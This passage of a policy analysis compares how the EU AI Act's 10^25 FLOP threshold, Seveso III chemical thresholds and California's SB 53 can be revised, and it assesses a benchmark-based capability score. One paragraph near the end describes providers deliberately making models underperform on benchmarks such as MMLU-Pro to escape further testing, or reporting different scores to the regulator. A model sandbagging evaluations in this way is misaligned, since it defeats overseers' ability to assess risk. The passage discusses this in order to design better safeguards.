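This calculation assumed that all of these hydrocarbons would dissolve and reach aquatic life. They made up 9.2% of the pitch, but according to the scientific file, at most 0.0014% of the pitch would dissolve in water. The assumption overstated the dissolved share by a factor of more than 6,000. In October 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had made a manifest error by failing to take the low solubility into account, and annulled the aquatic classification. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in November 2017, in *Commission v Bilbaína de Alquitranes*.

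Both courts asked whether the Commission had properly assessed the pitch's toxicity, and neither based its ruling on the costs of complying with Seveso III. If the pitch had been as toxic as the calculation implied, the expense of new safety reports would not have been a reason to overturn the classification. Judicial review can therefore correct bad science in CLP, but it does not make anyone consider whether a correct classification leads to a sensible tonnage threshold.

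The court challenge was also slow. The classification applied from April 2016 and remained in force until November 2017, because the General Court's annulment of a regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. An operator brought under Seveso III by the new classification would have had to notify the authority by April 2017, seven months before the classification ended.

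An AI company could bring a similar case if the Commission lowered the compute threshold and the company's model came under the heavier duties. The judges would probably leave the choice of threshold to the Commission, but they could ask whether it had considered the relevant evidence. The company would have a reasonable argument if the Commission had relied on efficiency estimates from small models and ignored contrary results from large ones.

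Members of the public would find it harder to challenge an increase in the threshold. Private parties generally have to show that an EU act concerns them directly, and someone who fears a poorly tested model would struggle to do that. A national government, the European Parliament or the Council can sue without meeting this condition, but a government that had asked for the increase would be unlikely to challenge it.

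The courts can also act when the Commission does nothing. In 2015 the General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by the December 2013 deadline. A case about the compute threshold would be much weaker, because Article 51(3) has no deadline. The government bringing it would have to prove that the 10^25 threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and that the Commission had no reasonable ground for waiting.

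### California's annual recommendation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, separates the review of its compute threshold from the decision to change it. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

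By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and take advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also look for definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The department sends its report to the state legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore the recommendations.

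An annual report does not guarantee a quick revision. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed an ordinary bill that year, the new threshold would normally apply from 1 January 2028. The largest training runs would have grown 4.6-fold in the meantime, at the yearly rate Epoch AI uses. The European Commission could in theory bring a new threshold into force three months after adopting it.

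The Commission's supposedly faster procedure has not led to faster revision. The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold for more than two years and appears not to have used it. For Seveso III, Parliament and the Council agreed on a completely new Annex I about 18 months after the Commission proposed it, while nitric acid's second reclassification took about three years from dossier to delegated act. The legislators had a strong reason to finish because the old chemical classes were due to disappear in June 2015, whereas the Commission has no such deadline for the compute threshold.

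This weakens but does not defeat the usual argument for delegation, that technology moves too fast for legislators. A legislature might still take years over a technical change that nobody was demanding. But delegation only makes a quick revision possible, and an official who would face criticism for any new threshold may prefer to keep the old one.

The 2012 compromise on Seveso III has the opposite weakness. Parliament and the Council kept control of the tonnages because changing them could greatly affect coverage, yet they left the Commission free to change coverage through CLP. As the nitric acid case showed, one reclassification could bring in dozens of sites without any elected body having to vote. The Commission's original request addressed a real problem but went too far, especially because the annex for the criteria was empty.

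Of the arrangements compared here, California's is the best at making officials explain why they have left a threshold unchanged. The EU could copy that feature while leaving the decision with the Commission. An annual public assessment of the 10^25 figure would give Parliament, national governments and the courts something specific to challenge, even in years when the Commission kept the figure.

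## How can a threshold be revised without abrupt changes in coverage?

Legislators can make a revision less abrupt by giving companies time to prepare or by moving the threshold in small steps. Under Seveso III, companies have one to two years to prepare the documents for a site that a reclassification brings under the law. The AI Act gives no similar period to providers whose models would be newly covered by a lower compute threshold, although the Commission could write a delay into the amendment. Neither law moves its threshold in small steps. Doing so would require frequent reviews, a formula, or a classification system for AI models like the one CLP provides for chemicals.

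### Time to comply under Seveso III

Seveso III sets deadlines according to why a site came under the law. The operator of a "new establishment", which is newly built or changes status because its stock changes, must submit the documents in advance. Operators of "other establishments", which include sites that a reclassification moves from the upper tier to the lower, have longer to do so.

| Document | New establishment | Other establishment |
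|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before construction, operation or the change in stock | Within 1 year |
| Accident prevention policy | Before construction, operation or the change in stock | Within 1 year |
| Safety report (upper tier) | Before construction, operation or the change in stock | Within 2 years |
| Internal emergency plan (upper tier) | Before operation or the change in stock | Within 2 years |

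The one- and two-year periods start on the date the Directive begins to apply to a site, so every site gets the same time no matter when that happens. The legislators therefore did not have to anticipate later reclassifications. Upper-tier sites that Seveso II already covered had only until June 2016 to update their safety reports, presumably because they had existing reports to start from.

A warehouse can hold a reclassified chemical for years before there is an external emergency plan, which covers the response outside the site. If the new classification of isophorone diisocyanate puts a warehouse in the upper tier in February 2027, its operator has until February 2029 to give the authority the information for the plan. The authority then has up to two years to draw it up, so the plan may not exist until February 2031, more than five and a half years after the EU published the new classification.

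The neighbours have some protection in the meantime. The operator must immediately take all necessary measures against major accidents, with no grace period, and the authority must close a site whose measures are seriously deficient. But the authority may not know about the site until the operator notifies it, so this protection could be weak in the first year.

Authorities also need the time. According to the European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), they had not tested 21% of existing external plans in the three years to 2022. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also cited a lack of staff or money. A reclassification that moved dozens of sites in one region into the upper tier at once would add to the backlog.

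### Two weeks under the AI Act

The AI Act's two-week notification period suits a model that its developer is still planning. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and of how many chips it can get. Two to six weeks before, small experiments give it a more reliable estimate. In the last two weeks it commits the chips and settles the design, and they think it can then be said to know that the model will cross the threshold. (Elsewhere in the study they put this point at one to three weeks before training, or three to four.) Training then usually takes two to six months, so the developer can prepare its evaluations before the model is finished.

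A lower threshold could cover a model that is already finished. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, and the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP from 1 March 2028. On a strict reading, the company must evaluate the model and protect it against theft from 1 March, and must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March. The two weeks might start earlier, because under the Act they can also run from the day a provider knows that its model will qualify. That could be the day the amendment appears in the Official Journal or, arguably, the day the Commission adopts it, though Parliament or the Council could still object at that point.

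The Act's transitional rule would not help this company. It gives models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, regardless of when the duties first apply to them. If the lower threshold took effect on 1 March 2027 instead, a model released in July 2025 would probably have five months to comply, while one released in September 2025 would have none. After August 2027, the rule will give no model extra time.

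The Commission could fill most of this gap itself by adopting a delegated act that applies only after a delay. Nothing in Articles 51 or 97 appears to prevent this, and the Commission does it routinely for CLP, where the 23rd adaptation gives suppliers about 19 months. A one-year delay seems reasonable for a lower compute threshold, since a company that trained its model under the old threshold may have no evaluations ready. It is less clear that the Commission could permanently exempt older models, because Article 51 applies the presumption to every model above the threshold, whatever its age.

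A change to the counting rule needs the same care, because it could suddenly raise the total for a provider's model above the threshold.

### Models that a higher threshold would release

If the Commission raised the threshold, some models would lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Act does not specify whether their providers would have to tell the Commission, how soon the Commission would have to remove the models from its public list, or what would happen to a serious incident already under investigation. Losing the presumption does not prove that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, so a cautious provider might keep complying until the Commission confirmed that it could stop. Seveso III has no exit procedure for reclassified substances either, but a site below every threshold tonnage is clearly outside the law.

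Models that the Commission had designated individually would keep their status because it does not depend on the threshold. Their providers could still cite the new figure when asking for a reassessment.

The Commission could also keep a released model under the heavier rules by designating it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the types of input and output, and the model's reach, which Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) study in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

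Röttger and colleagues argue that a popular chatbot can gradually shift public opinion through small biases, even if it is no longer among the most capable models. They consider such risks less severe than those of frontier models, but almost certainly real already. They suggest that larger providers report their number of monthly users to the authority.

Wide use is a sensible reason to keep monitoring an older model after the threshold rises. It is a weaker reason to keep all the heavier duties in place, since some of them, such as protecting the model against theft, do nothing about political bias.

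### Reviews on a schedule

Regular reviews could keep each change small if someone acts on them. Article 29 of Seveso III requires the Commission to report on the Directive every four years. The first report, which had to assess the scope, came out a year late, in September 2021. The second, due in September 2024, was also about a year late. The Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to Annex I after either report.

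In the second report, the European Commission calls the safety of batteries and hydrogen, particularly in warehouses and storage, a critical concern. Annex I sets specific tonnage thresholds for hydrogen but has no entry for batteries. The Commission does not propose adding one, and plans instead for authorities and experts to share knowledge and good practice. The Commission's main evidence that the Directive works is the low number of major accidents, about 22 a year from 2019 to 2022, compared with an average of just under 30 a year since 2005.

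Those figures are reassuring about the sites the law covers, but they can't show whether the thresholds are set at the right level. The Directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers. If the threshold for a poison was 50 tonnes and a warehouse holding 45 tonnes exploded, the accident would not count. A review of scope would have to look for accidents at sites just below the thresholds, which Article 29 does not require.

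The AI Act also has review clauses, but they don't single out the compute threshold. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. This annual review leaves out the compute threshold, which is probably the number in the Act that goes out of date fastest. A general evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, although the Act didn't require it to.

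Four years between reviews is reasonable for tonnages, which rarely become outdated on their own, but far too long for training compute. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Erben and colleagues report, the largest training runs would grow 256- to 625-fold between reviews. Raising the threshold to catch up in one step would remove many models from coverage on the same day.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold every six months, about the time it takes the largest training runs to double in size. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. If evaluations kept finding little risk in the models covered, the regulator would raise the threshold. They also recommend a permanent body that assesses the threshold continuously, because its staff would build expertise that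 an occasional committee would lack. They accept that continuous assessment would make changes harder for companies to predict.

To reduce that uncertainty, they propose that the regulator publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold, so that a company planning a training run could see roughly which rules would apply when the run finished. They also mention a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

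A six-month cycle would be hard to fit into the Act's procedure. The objection period for a delegated act can last six months, so one threshold might take effect just as the Commission was due to adopt the next. Consulting national experts would add more time. Annual revision looks more realistic, and the growth between revisions would still be only four- to fivefold.

### An indexed threshold

A formula would update the threshold without a new decision each time. Erben and colleagues describe a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would probably keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady from year to year. But the threshold could still move abruptly. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, no model released before xAI's Grok-3 has a training-compute estimate above 10^26 FLOP, so the indexed threshold would have been at most 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 alone would have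 raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, removing the presumption from GPT-4, Llama 3 405B and both of Mistral's listed models.

The formula would also give the leading developers some control over the rules for everyone else. A company could announce a very large run to lift the threshold above its older models, or keep one secret so that the threshold stays low and a rival's model remains covered. Erben and colleagues list such strategic disclosure as a drawback. Even figures reported honestly can be uncertain by a factor of two, which would make the threshold equally uncertain.

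They suggest a more robust version that follows the general trend in compute, which would avoid most of these problems. For example, the Commission could double the threshold every six months, quadrupling it each year. The table applies this doubling to some models whose compute outside researchers and regulators have estimated.

| Time from the start | Threshold (FLOP) | Models that lose the presumption |
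|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10^25 | None |
| 6 months | 2 × 10^25 | Mistral's smaller listed model, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 12 months | 4 × 10^25 | Mistral's larger listed model, GPT-4, Llama 3 405B |
| 18 months | 8 × 10^25 | None of these |
| 24 months | 1.6 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 |

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 in one step, all of these models except Claude Opus 4 would lose the presumption on the same day. Under the schedule, they lose it gradually over a year. Providers and the AI Office know the dates in advance, so the Office can decide which models to evaluate before they lose the presumption and which to designate.

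The Commission could probably put such a schedule into a single delegated act, since Parliament and the Council would see every figure before deciding whether to object. A formula based on the largest training run is legally more doubtful because the threshold would depend on what one company later disclosed. Other companies might not know the exact figure if that disclosure was confidential.

Indexing makes the changes smaller, but someone still has to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. A person who thinks the danger starts at a fixed level of capability would object to a steady rise as much as to a sudden one.

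### A classification system for AI models

New evidence can change Seveso III's coverage through CLP, one substance at a time. The AI Act could work similarly if experts maintained a capability scale and the Act applied its heavier duties above a certain point on it.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method that could serve as such a scale. The method combines results from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score. The Joint Research Centre published the proposal in the same collection as the study on compute thresholds.

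The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics set, and HumanEval tests programming. The full version would add two tests in which the model uses tools to work on software tasks.

The method starts with a table of scores for more than 30 models. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this weighted total as general capability. In their example it is

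Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × A + 1.98 × H − 5.25,

where M, G, A and H are the shares of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The regulator picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

For instance, a model with 68% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 88% on HumanEval would score 0.88, just below the threshold. Seven more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, would put the model above the threshold.

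The table shows how this compares with CLP.

| | CLP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| What experts classify | A substance | A model |
| How they test it | Toxicity and other hazard tests | A set of benchmarks |
| What marks the boundary | A fixed dose or concentration | The score of a reference model |
| Who maintains the system | ECHA's committee and the Commission | An expert group and the regulator |
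| How often the boundary moves | Rarely | Every six months |

The Commission could probably add a score like this to the AI Act by delegated act. Hobbhahn and colleagues did not study the legal classification of systemic risk and do not claim that their method is suitable for it.

One proposal is for the regulator to update the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months, perhaps with the help of the expert group. As the most advanced models improved, the threshold would rise and older models would no longer be covered. A chemical's category, by contrast, doesn't depend on how hazardous other chemicals are. Chlorine would stay in its category even if someone invented a far more toxic gas.

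If the Act referred to the score "as updated", coverage could change twice a year without Parliament or the Council having a chance to object. CLP's procedure would be worth copying, because each batch of changes needs a delegated act and applies only after a delay.

### Why models are harder to test than chemicals

A toxicity test can give a stable result because the substance does not change. Chlorine from any supplier is lethal at the same concentration, and another laboratory can repeat the test years later. An AI model's score depends much more on the test method. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and choosing the best of eight answers. They instead give no examples, ask the model to reason step by step, and average three runs for most of the question sets.

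A fixed protocol makes the scores comparable, and they argue that this is enough because the method only has to rank models. That is true for finding the most advanced models, but someone determined to misuse a model would not follow the protocol, so the score may understate what that person could get it to do.

Results from tests with tools are even less stable. The protocol would give each model a command line, Python and a file editor, and the regulator would update these as better tools appeared, so an unchanged model could score higher the next year. Erben and colleagues also point out that the provider may test a different version from the one it releases.

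Benchmarks can also become saturated or turn out to be flawed. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, because it then no longer distinguishes between them. They thought that HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro might be close, so half of the worked example was nearly out of date when it was published. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, one of the two software tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to add, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions.

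Replacing a benchmark changes the scale on which every model is scored. The regulator would have to run the reference model on the new tests to find the equivalent threshold, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn that model. The EU had a similar problem when CLP replaced the old toxicity classes, but that happened once in several decades. A set of benchmarks could need the same work every six months, although each change would be smaller.

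Providers could also make their models score badly on purpose. Under the cheapest version of the method, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, so a provider would only have to do badly on that one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues think a poor public score would hurt a company's reputation, and they would let the regulator's own result replace the provider's if the regulator's was substantially higher. Reputation is a weak deterrent for a provider that can report one score to the regulator and advertise a better one from another method. Testing by the regulator is a much stronger safeguard, but it requires staff and access to the model.

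These differences are real, though chemical classification is less tidy than the comparison suggests, since nitric acid took ten years. A more basic difference is that a toxicity test measures the harm itself, whereas these benchmarks measure general ability, which is only indirect evidence of the harm a model could do. For example, a model could be mediocre at mathematics and still be unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen.

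### Whether an imperfect score would be better than a fixed number

A benchmark-based threshold should be compared with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which also has faults. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their approach "potentially" more robust than counting FLOP, because better training data can make a model more capable without adding compute. The AI developer Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that models above a compute threshold may pose no more risk than those below it. It also warns that developers may manipulate their compute figures, so gaming is a risk with compute thresholds as well as benchmarks.

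Noise in a benchmark score matters mainly for models close to the threshold, such as the one that was seven answers short, while the error in a fixed compute threshold grows every year.

On this evidence, a capability score would probably match the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number would. The case that it would also reflect risk better is weaker, because a model's general ability does not always match how dangerous it is. Adding tests of dangerous skills would help, but the regulator might have to keep the questions secret, which would prevent providers from testing their own models in advance.

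Since notification before training has to rely on compute, the Commission could keep the compute threshold for that purpose and use the score to decide which models remain subject to the heavier duties. A provider that wanted to rebut the presumption would then know what evidence to bring. The Commission could also use high scores to find capable small models to consider designating.

Used this way, the score would let older models leave coverage at different times, each when its own results fell below those of the reference model. A change in the compute threshold would then matter less. To stop models near the boundary from moving in and out every six months, the Commission could require a model to score below the threshold at two updates in a row before it leaves.
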